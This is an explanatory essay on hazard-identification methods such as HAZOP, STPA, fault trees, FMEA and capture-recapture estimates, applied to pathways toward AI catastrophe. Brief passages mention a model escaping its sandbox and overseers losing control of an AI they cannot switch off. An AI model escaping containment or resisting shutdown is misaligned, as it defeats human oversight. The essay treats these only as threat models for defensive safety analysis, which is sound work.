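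The extra meetings are probably the smallest obstacle to the wider study. New South Wales's guidelines put accurate and complete information first among the things that make a HAZOP effective, but there is no up-to-date diagram of how rival AI companies influence one another. The people who know most about that influence work for the rivals and may not be free to attend. A team studying a plant can name the person who has to fix a problem, but no employee of one AI company can be assigned to make its competitors keep their standards. A regulator could run the wider study and act on some of the results, though only within its own country.

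The team also has to write the intent. A pipe's designer can explain what the pipe is for, but nobody designed the competition between AI companies, and governments, workers and shareholders would describe its purpose differently. If the team writes "people can overrule AI systems and do without them", it has already thought of losing control, so it has the most important idea before it uses any guidewords. The guidewords then help it work out how that might happen.

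EHAZOP looks for deviations from people's expectations rather than from a designer's intent, so it doesn't need a designer. But expectations change. If AI takes over a few more decisions each year and people get used to it, each year will deviate only slightly from what they expected the year before, and a team might reasonably dismiss every deviation as minor. Comparing each year with a fixed date, such as 2026, would make the change obvious. But the team would then also have to go through all the changes since 2026 that people are glad of and decide which were part of the problem.

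## Control loops and top-down decomposition as alternatives to guidewords

A HAZOP team looks for departures from what somebody intended, so it can miss an accident in which every part works as intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with engines to slow its descent. The software had to cut the engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. The legs shook as they unfolded, as engineers had expected, and the sensors detected the shaking. The software followed its instructions, treating the signal as a landing and cutting the engines 40 metres above the ground.

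System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method Leveson and Thomas developed at MIT, treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a *controller*, such as a pilot, a program or a manager, gives commands to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* about it. The controller chooses its commands using a *process model*, its picture of the process's current state. The lander's process model was wrong because its software registered a landing while the spacecraft was still in the air.

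### From losses to unsafe orders

An analyst using STPA first lists the *losses*, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as deaths or a long power failure. The analyst then lists the system states that would lead to a loss if the surroundings were as bad as possible. Leveson and Thomas call these states hazards, but they use the word more narrowly than ISO and IEC do, so "hazardous states" is clearer. Leveson and Thomas exclude any state that the system has to be in to do its job, so an overflowing petrol tank is a hazardous state but a full one is not. In the release example, a model's hacking ability also has legitimate uses, so the hazardous state is that people outside the company can use a model too capable for its safeguards.

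Leveson and Thomas recommend choosing states that the system's designers can control. A nuclear engineer can control whether the plant releases radiation, but not the wind that carries it towards a city. An AI company has a good deal of control over who uses its models, but can't control how well a country defends its power grid.

In the second step the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. Orders go down the diagram and feedback goes up. A simple one for the release decision might contain these loops:

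| Controller | Controls | Orders | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The company | Demand information; order a withdrawal | Incident reports |
| Managers | Testing, release and safeguards | Start testing; approve a release; block requests for help with hacking; withdraw a model | Test reports; warnings from monitoring staff |
| Testers | The model under test | Start a task; stop a task | The model's answers |
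| Monitoring staff | Users | Suspend an account | Records of use |

The diagram shows which orders a controller can send, not whether anyone obeys them. Drawing it can already reveal problems, such as a controller that gets no feedback about what it controls, or two controllers that can send conflicting orders.

The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*, the orders that would lead to a hazardous state in some situation. Leveson and Thomas list four ways an order can be unsafe, and the table applies them to two of the managers' orders.

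| How the order is unsafe | Approving a release with ordinary safeguards | Blocking requests for help with hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Managers reject an update that would have fixed a dangerous flaw in a model already in use | Managers leave the requests unblocked although the model can break into power grids |
| Given when harmful | Managers approve a model that is too capable for those safeguards | Managers block every security question while a hospital is using the model to stop an attack |
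| Wrong time or order | Managers approve the release before the testers have finished | Managers start blocking after criminals have found the flaws they need |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply, because approval is a single act | Managers lift the block after three quiet months, while criminals are still looking for flaws |

Each entry has to describe the situation as well as the order, because if approving a release were always dangerous, the company would never have given its managers the power to do it. Refusing to release an update can also be dangerous, and the table includes this case, which a list of worries about reckless companies would probably omit.

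### In what sense the four types are exhaustive

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". An order can go wrong only if the controller fails to give it, gives the wrong order for the situation, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or applies it for the wrong length of time. Each of these failures is one of the four types. An order of the wrong strength, such as braking too gently, or in the wrong direction counts as the wrong order for the situation.

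The four types are logically complete, like the branches of TASRA's decision tree, but they cover only the orders in the diagram. If the company's diagram had no order to withdraw a released model, the analyst would never consider withdrawing one too late. The analyst also has to imagine the dangerous situations, because managers could approve a release in countless circumstances and the four types don't specify which of them matter.

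The types also make awkward taxonomy categories because a pathway's type can change with the wording. Suppose an aircraft's automatic brakes release too early. If the analyst treats braking as one continuous command, it stopped too soon. If the design has separate commands to start and stop braking, the stop command came at the wrong time. Leveson and Thomas point out that the analyst finds the problem either way, which is what matters in a search. But two people counting pathways by type would have to agree on the wording first.

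So far, most of this would be familiar to a HAZOP team. "Not given" is much like the guideword NO, the timing errors correspond to EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER, and most of the other guidewords would come under "given when harmful". The larger difference is in the fourth step, when the analyst looks for causes.

### Why a controller gives the wrong order

For years this last step was the loosest part of STPA. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4*, a set of training slides, records a complaint that it felt "ad-hoc" next to the search for unsafe orders, and presents a stricter version. The analyst sorts the possible causes by whether the controller gave the unsafe order and what happened on either side of it. Take the managers' approval of a model that is too capable for ordinary safeguards:

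| Did the managers approve? | What else happened | Example | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | They had correct information | The threshold was too high | Check the threshold against attacks that people have carried out with similar models |
| Yes | Their information was wrong or missing | The test understated the model's ability | Set a minimum number of attempts at each task |
| No | The release system received an approval anyway | It reused the approval of an earlier version | Tie each approval to a single file |
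| No | No approval arrived, but the model got out | A thief copied it, or it escaped from its sandbox | Strengthen security around the stored model and the sandbox |

The four rows don't overlap, and together they cover every way a model that is already too capable could reach people outside the company. Each row also has its own safeguard, so the four would make a decent small taxonomy. The last row contains theft and escape, which the analyst finds by starting from a release decision even though neither involves one. Theft was on the manager's ad hoc list but missing from the guideword worksheet.

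Thomas combines these four rows with the four types of unsafe order, which gives 16 patterns for each order. The nine orders in the control structure above would produce at most 144 patterns, slightly fewer than the 165 guideword prompts for the same company.

The patterns are only starting points, and the analyst still needs judgement to find specific causes. Thomas's simplest suggestion is to ask people who know the system. For more rigour, the analyst can go through a general model of the controller, including its responsibilities, how it makes decisions, its internal model of the process, and how it updates that model. The slides also list common causes, but the list is incomplete and ends with "Etc."

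Thomas reports that every use of the stricter version has found important scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. It takes longer to teach, and it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. This is the developer's assessment, so it deserves some caution.

### Feedback and the mistaken picture

Leveson and Thomas give several reasons a controller can be wrong about the system it controls: feedback can be false, correct but misread or ignored, late or missing, or never designed into the system. Guidewords work well for late or false feedback because the company intended it to be timely and accurate. They work less well for feedback that nobody planned, since its absence doesn't deviate from the design.

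Suppose the company tests its model once, before release. Over the next six months, outsiders connect it to better tools, which makes it much more dangerous. The managers still think it can do only what it could when they tested it, even though every report they were due to receive was correct and arrived on time.

An analyst using STPA can find this gap by asking what feedback each controller needs to carry out its responsibilities. In Leveson and Thomas's example of aircraft brakes, a control unit that has to pulse the brakes during a skid must be able to detect the skid, so it needs to receive the wheel speed. Similarly, if managers are responsible for withdrawing a model that has become too dangerous, they need to know how dangerous it is now, so someone has to keep testing it with the tools that people are using.

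Missing feedback can also change how people behave. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator didn't reproduce this, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The best repair was to change the software rather than the pedals.

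STPA also does better than a HAZOP when the score is correct but a release is approved because the threshold is too high. In STPA, an order is unsafe if it leads to a hazardous state, whatever the procedure was. The analyst would therefore record the approval as unsafe and the threshold as its cause, but someone would still have to suspect that the threshold was too high.

### What researchers have done with STPA on AI

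The early work was about whether people in the industry would want such a method. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The researchers introduced them to STPA and an older method, *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), and asked for their first impressions. In FMEA, the analyst lists what each part of a system or step of a process has to do, how it could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and detection, and multiplies the scores to rank the failures.

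The interviews suggested that both methods could give risk management a useful structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. The interviewees were reacting to a description of the methods, so their answers are evidence about how acceptable the methods are, not about how many hazards they find.

A later paper, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), applied STPA to three systems: a Dutch program that used linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learned to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes, and a group of image generators that artists used for storyboards. The researchers spoke to people who built or used the systems, and for the insulin project they held monthly meetings over eight months.

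The researchers found that the steps of STPA carried over to AI but had to be adapted differently for each of the three systems, which varied in opacity, autonomy and complexity. They turned this experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). In their view, an analyst who follows it can find hazards that build up from several unrelated problems, take social causes into account, trace each harm to someone able to reduce it, and keep watching for new hazards. Tracing harms to people is especially useful for a taxonomy, because a category is easier to act on when it is clear who has to act. But none of the three systems could cause a catastrophe. The researchers also point out that engineers usually agree on what counts as a crash, whereas people disagree about which effects of AI are harms. Such disagreements affect the list of losses and everything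 derived from it.

The first detailed application to the most advanced models came a year later, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). Mylius went through all four steps for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The analysis began with six losses and 18 hazardous states, focused on one of each, and traced the causes of four unsafe control actions. The causes were technical, human, organisational and operational, and some involved missing feedback. Including several of them would have strengthened an existing outline of the argument that the system was safe, though the outline was never meant to be exhaustive.

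Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes. The four actions were chosen to illustrate a range of problems, so we can't infer much from their variety about how common each kind is. The study is better evidence that the method is practical. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

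Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, came closest to building a taxonomy. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) They took a simple loop in which people oversee a system that contains an AI, and for each part of the loop they listed how the AI's characteristics could lead to a loss of control. Other analysts can use the resulting table of prompts much like guidewords.

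Many of the prompts concern what the overseers believe about the AI. The overseers may underestimate or overestimate its abilities, misjudge its goals, or fail to notice that conditions have changed since its training. Other prompts concern how the overseers make decisions. They may decide too slowly for an AI that acts in seconds. They may know that they should switch it off but refuse to because essential services depend on it. They may also relax a safeguard after a period in which only luck prevented accidents.

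Barrett and Bruvere's group presents the same table rows in two orders. Engineers responsible for a particular system can read from effects to causes, and people who write rules for AI can read from causes to effects. This is a sensible way to avoid the argument over whether to sort pathways by cause or by harm.

The group tried the table on one invented case and found that it was easy to use and that many of its rows applied. They call it preliminary and know of no method that guarantees finding every pathway. Their control loop leaves out systems with several AI agents, AIs that improve themselves, and systems with no single controller. The catastrophe literature is largely about such cases, so the table covers much less of it than the phrase "loss of control" might suggest.

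### Working down from a harm

An analyst using STPA starts from a loss but searches mainly among orders and feedback. With a *fault tree*, the analyst chooses one harm and works down from it to its causes. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish nuclear industry, explains the method with two pumps, A and B, that have to supply a tank with water for four hours. Either pump can do this alone.

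1. The analyst writes the harm, "too little water", at the top of the tree.
2. Both pumps have to fail for this to happen, so the analyst joins "pump A fails" and "pump B fails" to the top with an AND gate.
3. Each pump can fail in any of four ways, which the analyst joins to it with an OR gate.
4. The analyst lists the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm, which engineers call *minimal cut sets*. Here each one pairs a failure of pump A with a failure of pump B, so there are 4 × 4 = 16.

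If the eight basic failures are independent and each has a 1% chance, any given pair has a 0.01% chance of occurring together, and the chance that at least one of the 16 pairs occurs is about 0.16%. This estimate would be far too low if something missing from the tree, such as a power cut, could stop both pumps at once.

An AI attack on a power grid might require three conditions to be true together, so a small tree for it would join the rows of this table with an AND gate and the items within each row with an OR gate.

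| Needed for the blackout | Ways it could come about |
|---|---|
| A model can break into the grid's systems | The company trains one |
| Attackers can use the model | The company releases it after a test that understates its ability; managers release it despite a high score; a thief copies it |
| The grid's defences fail | The attack uses a flaw nobody knew about; operators have not repaired a known flaw |

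This tree has 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 minimal cut sets, each of which is a pathway. A perfect test would remove only two of them, because managers could still ignore the score and a thief could still copy the model. Reliable defences would remove all six. An unstructured list of dangers doesn't show how many pathways each safeguard would remove. But the six pathways can overlap, because a thief may copy a model that the company later releases.

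Teikari mainly criticizes fault trees for giving no guidance on which harm to put at the top. A thorough tree for a blackout contains nothing about an engineered plague. Trees for large systems also grow very complex, and causes such as a bad management decision made years earlier are difficult to include.

In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a tree of pathways to a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. A tree with that event at the top can show in detail how such an AI might come to exist and what would have to go wrong afterwards. But it has no branch for criminals who black out a country using a model less intelligent than they are. Critch and Russell's six types are also based on fault tree logic, but they start from the much broader event of harm to a whole society, so they cover more cases in less detail.

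### Taking apart the AI and its surroundings

One way to avoid choosing a single harm is to decompose the whole situation. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* does this as part of a 2025 framework that adapts probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a standard approach in the nuclear industry. It separates the AI, its environment and the interaction between them, and organises the hazards under four categories of "aspects":

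- *Capabilities* are general abilities of the AI, such as reasoning, learning and acting on its own.
- *Domain knowledge* is expertise that could enable harm, such as knowledge of biology or of security flaws.
- *Affordances* are the ways in which the AI can interact with the world, including its tools, its speed and the process by which the company releases it.
- *Impact domains* are the places where harm finally occurs: individuals, society and the biosphere.

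Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. The first three categories describe where a pathway starts, and the impact domains describe where it ends. An assessor can therefore work forward from a capability to the harms it could lead to, or backward from a harm to the capabilities that could produce it.

For the release example, an assessor might start from the model's knowledge of software, add its access to tools and a faulty release process, and arrive at damage to society's infrastructure. Another might work backward from the aspect "Collective Autonomy & Governance" and ask what kind of AI could weaken people's ability to govern themselves. That question could lead the assessor to a scenario in which people lose control gradually.

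Pairing aspects can also reveal less familiar dangers. The taxonomy's five areas of high-risk knowledge and 18 aspects of impact make 90 pairs. Many will suggest nothing useful, but combining knowledge of the life sciences with damage to ecosystems might suggest an engineered organism that destroys wild plants. An assessor who thinks of biological risk mainly as weapons against people could easily overlook this danger.

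The division into an AI, its environment and their interaction leaves nothing out, but the same is true of any object and its surroundings. The list of aspects is the informative part, and it rests on judgement. It doesn't include competition between developers, for example, so an assessor would have to think of that while considering the release process. The project's website lists the aspects, and its makers plan to add examples of the clusters and hazards below them. Until then, the taxonomy mainly helps assessors decide where to look. It also works better as a set of labels than as exclusive categories, since one attack on a power grid involves aspects from all four categories.

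### Three directions of search

A fault tree starts from the harm and works down to its causes. FMEA starts from the parts and works up to the effects of their failures. STPA starts from the losses but works outwards from the control loop, covering the information the controller receives and how its orders are carried out. Each starting point makes some AI pathways easier to find than others. The entries below are predictions from how the methods work, not experimental results.

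| Pathway | From the harm down | From the part up | From the control loop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scoring program leaves out tasks that crashed | Easy to miss, unless the tree is very detailed | Likely to appear, because one part fails | Likely to appear as wrong feedback |
| A correct score falls just below a threshold that is too high | May appear as one reason for the release | Easy to miss, because no part fails | Likely to appear as a bad rule for deciding |
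| Two armies' AIs misread each other and start a war | Likely to appear if war is a chosen harm | Easy to miss, because each AI may work as built | Likely to appear if the diagram includes both armies |
| People depend on an AI too much to switch it off | Likely to appear if loss of control is a chosen harm | Easy to miss, because the AI works well | Likely to appear as an order that nobody gives |
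| Automated companies use up farmland and water | Likely to appear if famine is a chosen harm | Easy to miss, because every company does its job | Hard to find, because nobody controls the companies as a group |

FMEA looks weakest here because most of these catastrophes don't start with a broken part. It would still suit the testing software, where mundane faults matter and engineers can list the parts. Top-down decomposition, which starts from the harm, looks strong only because the table assumes that someone has already chosen the right harm. STPA also needs a list of losses, but a loss can be as general as "mass death", which covers plagues, wars and blackouts without anyone having to name them. A slow decline in people's ability to govern themselves might kill nobody, so the list would need a separate entry for it.

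Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure doesn't normally show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. At Buncefield, an analyst could have used one to find the sticking gauge and the switch without its padlock, but would have needed another method to predict how far the vapour cloud would spread. The AI equivalent of the cloud might be a hacking technique that one model discovers and criminals then copy from one another. It would spread without orders from any controller, and withdrawing the model wouldn't stop it.

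Competition between AI companies is hard to analyze with STPA for a related reason. Leveson and Thomas define control as making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, and nobody makes such decisions for the whole industry. An analyst can still draw the companies side by side and look for a controller above them. If no one could make all of them slow down at once, the analyst can record the missing controller as a problem, whereas a HAZOP team would first have to write a design intent for the competition.

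The problem is harder for superintelligence, which people may be unable to control at all. Barrett and Bruvere's group accepts that STPA might then have no working control structure to analyse. They argue that trying the analysis could still be worthwhile, because designers who can't draw a loop that would keep the system under control have a good reason not to build it.

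## Whether two teams or two methods find the same hazards

The case for using STPA on one pathway and a fault tree on another is based mostly on how the methods work. Researchers have also tested hazard identification methods by giving the same system to separate teams and comparing their lists. The systems included military equipment, hospital drugs, car brakes and software, all much simpler than an AI company and its rivals. Even so, the teams often disagreed about what could go wrong.

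### Three measures of a search

People often criticise safety analyses as incomplete, but Suokas objected in *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) that hardly anyone had tested this scientifically. The paper proposed three measures of how well a search for hazards had gone, and *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) gives their formulas.

Suppose two HAZOP teams study the same release process. One finds 12 hazards and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists, so together they find 14. Analysts using other methods then find two more that a HAZOP should have revealed. Later accidents involve five hazards, three of which the HAZOP teams had listed.

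| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards one team found ÷ hazards all the teams found | 12 ÷ 14 = 86% for the first team |
| Coverage | Hazards found with the method ÷ hazards found with any method that fall within this method's scope | 14 ÷ 16 = 88% |
| Validity | Hazards in accident reports that the method also revealed ÷ all hazards in accident reports | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |

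Caseley and colleagues report that HAZOP reached 100% reliability in only one of Suokas's three studies. Reliability fell as low as 50% when the count included deviations and permanent weaknesses as well as hazards. Coverage was 89%, and validity was 71% when judged against real accidents. Experience did not always help, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

Validity is the most useful of these measures, but nobody can calculate it for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Researchers can measure agreement between teams without an accident or a true list of hazards. Two teams whose lists overlap little can't both be close to complete. If each team lists 50 real hazards and they share 17, there are at least 83 hazards, so neither team has found more than about 60% of them. Close agreement is weaker evidence about completeness, because both teams may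 have missed the same hazards.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have tags. *Capture-recapture* applies this idea to hazards, with one team's list as the tagged animals and the other's as the second catch.

1. One team finds N₁ hazards and another finds N₂, with N₁₂ on both lists.
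2. The second team has therefore found a fraction N₁₂ / N₁ of the hazards on the first team's list.
3. If the first list is a fair sample of all N hazards, the second team has found about the same fraction of the whole, so N₂ / N = N₁₂ / N₁.
4. Rearranging gives N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂.

In an example from Caseley and colleagues, one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 30, including 15 (75%) of the first team's 20. If the second team's 30 hazards are also 75% of the total, the total is 40. The two lists together contain 35, so about five hazards are still missing.

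The formula assumes that the teams search independently. If they use the same checklist, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. If they use methods that direct them to different parts of the system, the lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

It also assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 100 hazards. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 50 hard ones. On average each team finds 50, and they share 0.81 × 50 + 0.01 × 50 = 41. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Since the teams have found 59 between them, they would conclude that only about two are missing, when 41 are.

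Finally, somebody has to decide which entries describe the same hazard. A strict judge will find fewer matches than a lenient one, and so get a higher estimate.

### Two contractors with the same requirements

Caseley and colleagues tried the formula on a British defence project in which two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a mobile land platform. Both contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent almost the same time, 344 and 350 hours, on three tasks that included drawing up a preliminary list of hazards. An independent safety auditor compared the two contractors' lists halfway through this phase of the project. A second auditor, who did not see the first auditor's results, compared the lists at the end.

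Some entries differed only in wording, but others took more judgement to match. For example, one contractor listed "exposure to excessive noise" and the other listed "high audible noise level", which could also cover noise that reveals a position to an enemy. Matching was hardest when the contractors had divided a problem differently. One had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, while the other had written only "human error". Some entries had no match, such as excessive vibration on one contractor's list and inadequate ventilation on the other's.

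At the end of the phase, the two contractors had listed 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47. Together they had listed 46, which suggests that they had missed about one. Halfway through the phase, they had listed 45 and 33, with only 22 in common. These halfway counts exclude some optional features that the customer later dropped. The estimated total was then about 68, compared with 56 listed.

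Caseley and colleagues suggest that the lists grew closer because the search had matured. That is plausible, but a different auditor did the second comparison, and a more lenient auditor would also have found more matches. If five of the 35 matches were wrong, the final estimate would be 55 instead of 47. The contractors' shared standard and similar methods probably made their lists more alike, which would make the estimate too low. But their designs differed, so some hazards on one list may not have existed in the other design, which would make the estimate too high.

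The contractors agreed less about how bad the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. Seven ratings differed by one level, three by two levels and two by three levels, which is the difference between "negligible" and "catastrophic". Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials than the other. Comparing the lists was still useful, because the ministry could tell the winning contractor about hazards it might have overlooked.

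### Two workshops at a warfarin service

Teams that have only a few hours can disagree much more. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied a London service in which pharmacists manage patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and adjust their doses based on regular blood tests.

The researchers ran two workshops on the same day with different participants. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. Both groups had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the service's tasks, from obtaining a list of patients to ending the appointment.

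One group used the *structured what-if technique* (SWIFT), a fairly quick method in which facilitators ask questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" The other used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare, and rated each failure for likelihood and severity.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Matched by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
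| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other listed as a single entry. Two researchers compared the lists separately and at first agreed only moderately, so they added a category for partial matches. In one partial match, the HFMEA group listed a failure to identify patients' special requirements, while the SWIFT group listed only a failure to identify their transport needs.

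Potts and colleagues used the Chapman method, a version of the capture-recapture formula, to estimate that there were 190 risks in total. The groups had listed about 110 between them, so about 80 would still be missing. The researchers counted each partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches as full matches would lower the estimated total to about 150, and not counting them at all would raise it to about 260.

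The groups also disagreed about the most serious risks. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. The SWIFT group chose three risks as especially important. The HFMEA group had listed two of those but had not rated them highly. In an exercise on an ammonia plant, by contrast, all seven teams found the most important events.

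Both groups missed some serious risks because the researchers had limited the system diagram to tasks under the service's direct control. Investigations of past incidents and interviews with staff had strongly suggested that the worst risks arose when patients moved between this service and others, such as their family doctors. Neither group said much about those moves. The HFMEA group discussed the wider problem of patients not understanding their treatment, but set it aside because it didn't fit the procedure.

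Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the service takes blood samples. They also didn't consider that a patient's paper and electronic records might not match. An estimate based on the overlap between the lists can't account for risks that neither group had much chance of finding.

The study was small because only two groups of five people were eligible. The SWIFT workshop lasted two hours and the HFMEA workshop six, including lunch, and nine of the ten participants wanted more time. The facilitators might have carried ideas from the first session into the second, but that would have made the lists more alike. The main difficulty is that the groups differed in members and methods, so the study can't separate the two effects.

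### Two hospital teams with the same method

In an earlier study, two teams from different hospitals in one English health trust both used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams described the process in much the same way and listed 50 possible failures each, but only 17 were on both lists. Each team therefore found 34% of the failures the other listed, about the same share as in the warfarin study, where both the teams and the methods differed. The two studies covered different processes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that who does the analysis may matter as much as which method they use.

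*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compared the teams' findings with incident reports from 2006 to early 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were doses that staff had failed to give, the most commonly reported failure, which both teams had missed. In the remaining two, a prescriber had specified the wrong way of giving the drug.

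There were few incident reports, and staff don't report everything that goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other health workers to review the findings, but only three replied. One of them, a consultant, noticed that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. These are ordinary parts of prescribing, so a team can miss even hazards that are familiar to people in the field.

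### Comparing STPA, FMEA and fault trees

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes an experiment at the University of Stuttgart in which 21 students used three methods to find safety requirements for software. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used all three methods, each on a different system. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. The groups had training in each method and up to two hours for each task.

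| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

Students reported the most requirements with STPA, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found that the difference from each of the other methods was statistically significant. STPA also took the longest, but the extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Students took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA and reported 36% more requirements.

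The shares in the first row add up to 100%. They would add up to more if the lists overlapped and the total counted each shared requirement only once. So either the lists had nothing in common, which seems unlikely, or the total counted some requirements more than once. The percentages are therefore better evidence of the lists' length than of their coverage. The types of requirement came partly from a classification by Leveson, who developed STPA, and this may have favoured her method. Each average is also based on only three lists, all made by students with little experience of safety analysis.

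A comparison by more experienced analysts found less difference. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't respond. One researcher found 21 hazards with FMEA, and another had already found 22 with STPA. Together the lists contained 30 different hazards, and the two methods found broadly similar types. STPA gave more detailed causes, while FMEA gave scores for ranking the hazards.

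The shared hazards were hard to count. Sulaman and colleagues report 13, but their detailed comparison matches 13 FMEA hazards with only 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two from FMEA. Capture-recapture gives a total of about 36 hazards if 13 are shared and 42 if 11 are. The study also had only one analyst for each method, so they couldn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst.

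The table below puts the four comparisons side by side. Apart from the warfarin estimate, the totals come from the simple formula.

| System | Sizes of the lists | Shared | Different hazards listed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence equipment, halfway | 45 and 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| Defence equipment, end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |
| Warfarin service | 61 and 72 | About 23 | About 110 | 190 |
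| Hospital antibiotics | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |
| Collision avoidance | 21 and 22 | 11 to 13 | 30 | 36 to 42 |

The highest agreement came from professional teams that had worked on the problem for hundreds of hours, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the time spent was the reason. Each study also counted something different as a hazard, and lists that split hazards more finely are less likely to match.

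### Guidewords against unaided judgement

These studies compare one structured method with another, or two teams using the same one, so they don't show whether a structured method does better than people writing down what they can think of. There is little evidence on this. One fairly close test comes from software design, where Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues ran two randomised experiments (*HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases*, 2015).

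Participants read descriptions of how people would use a program, step by step, and noted events that could interrupt each step, such as a missing form or an expired credit card. Half of them used the 11 HAZOP guidewords, and the other half worked however they liked. Everyone worked alone for an hour. The researchers removed invalid events and duplicates, then pooled the events that anyone in either experiment had found. They calculated what share of this pool each person had found, counting only events from the steps that the person had reached.

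| | Students, unaided | Students, guidewords | Professionals, unaided | Professionals, guidewords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 9 | 9 | 32 | 32 |
| Average share of events found | 17% | 26% | 15% | 19% |
| Average steps read per minute | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.77 | 1.04 |

Guidewords helped people find a larger share of the events in the steps they read, and the difference was statistically significant in both experiments. But guidewords also slowed people down. In an hour, the average student read about 38 of the 156 steps with guidewords and about 134 without them. Multiplying each person's speed by the share of events they found gives a rough estimate of how much they found overall. If events were spread evenly across the steps, unaided students found nearly three times as many as students with guidewords, and unaided professionals found about 45% more. So guidewords seem most useful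 when a team has time to analyze the whole system, and a company with only one afternoon might do better without them.

This comparison may be a little unfair to guidewords, because the people using them were still learning the method. Jurkiewicz and colleagues also point out that fewer people reached the later steps, so fewer events were known there. That made it easier to score well on those steps, which mostly helped the unaided readers, who worked faster.

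The guideword NO led to almost half of the useful events, while AS WELL AS led to fewer than 1%. This may be partly because NO came first on the list. AS WELL AS was more useful on the Clyde oil platform, so it would be unwise to drop a guideword just because it did badly in software.

The experiments have other limits as evidence about catastrophe. Most of the events were ordinary problems such as missing or incorrect data, and the participants couldn't discuss them as a HAZOP team would. The analysis also excluded 18 of the 82 professionals because they didn't complete the task. But even with guidewords, nobody found as many as half of the known events in the steps they read. If five professionals each had an independent 19% chance of finding any given event, they would find about 65% between them. People tend to notice the same easy events, so the true figure would probably be lower.

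### Comparing lists of AI pathways

An AI company could run a similar test on its release process by having two teams study it separately and compare their lists of hazards before discussing them. This would double the time spent in meetings, but the second team might find many hazards that the first missed.

Because people who list AI risks borrow so much from one another's lists, two teams' lists would probably overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimated total would be too low. Two teams that asked the same AI model for ideas would have the same problem. The company could reduce it by adding people from other fields, such as hospital managers or power grid engineers, to one of the teams.

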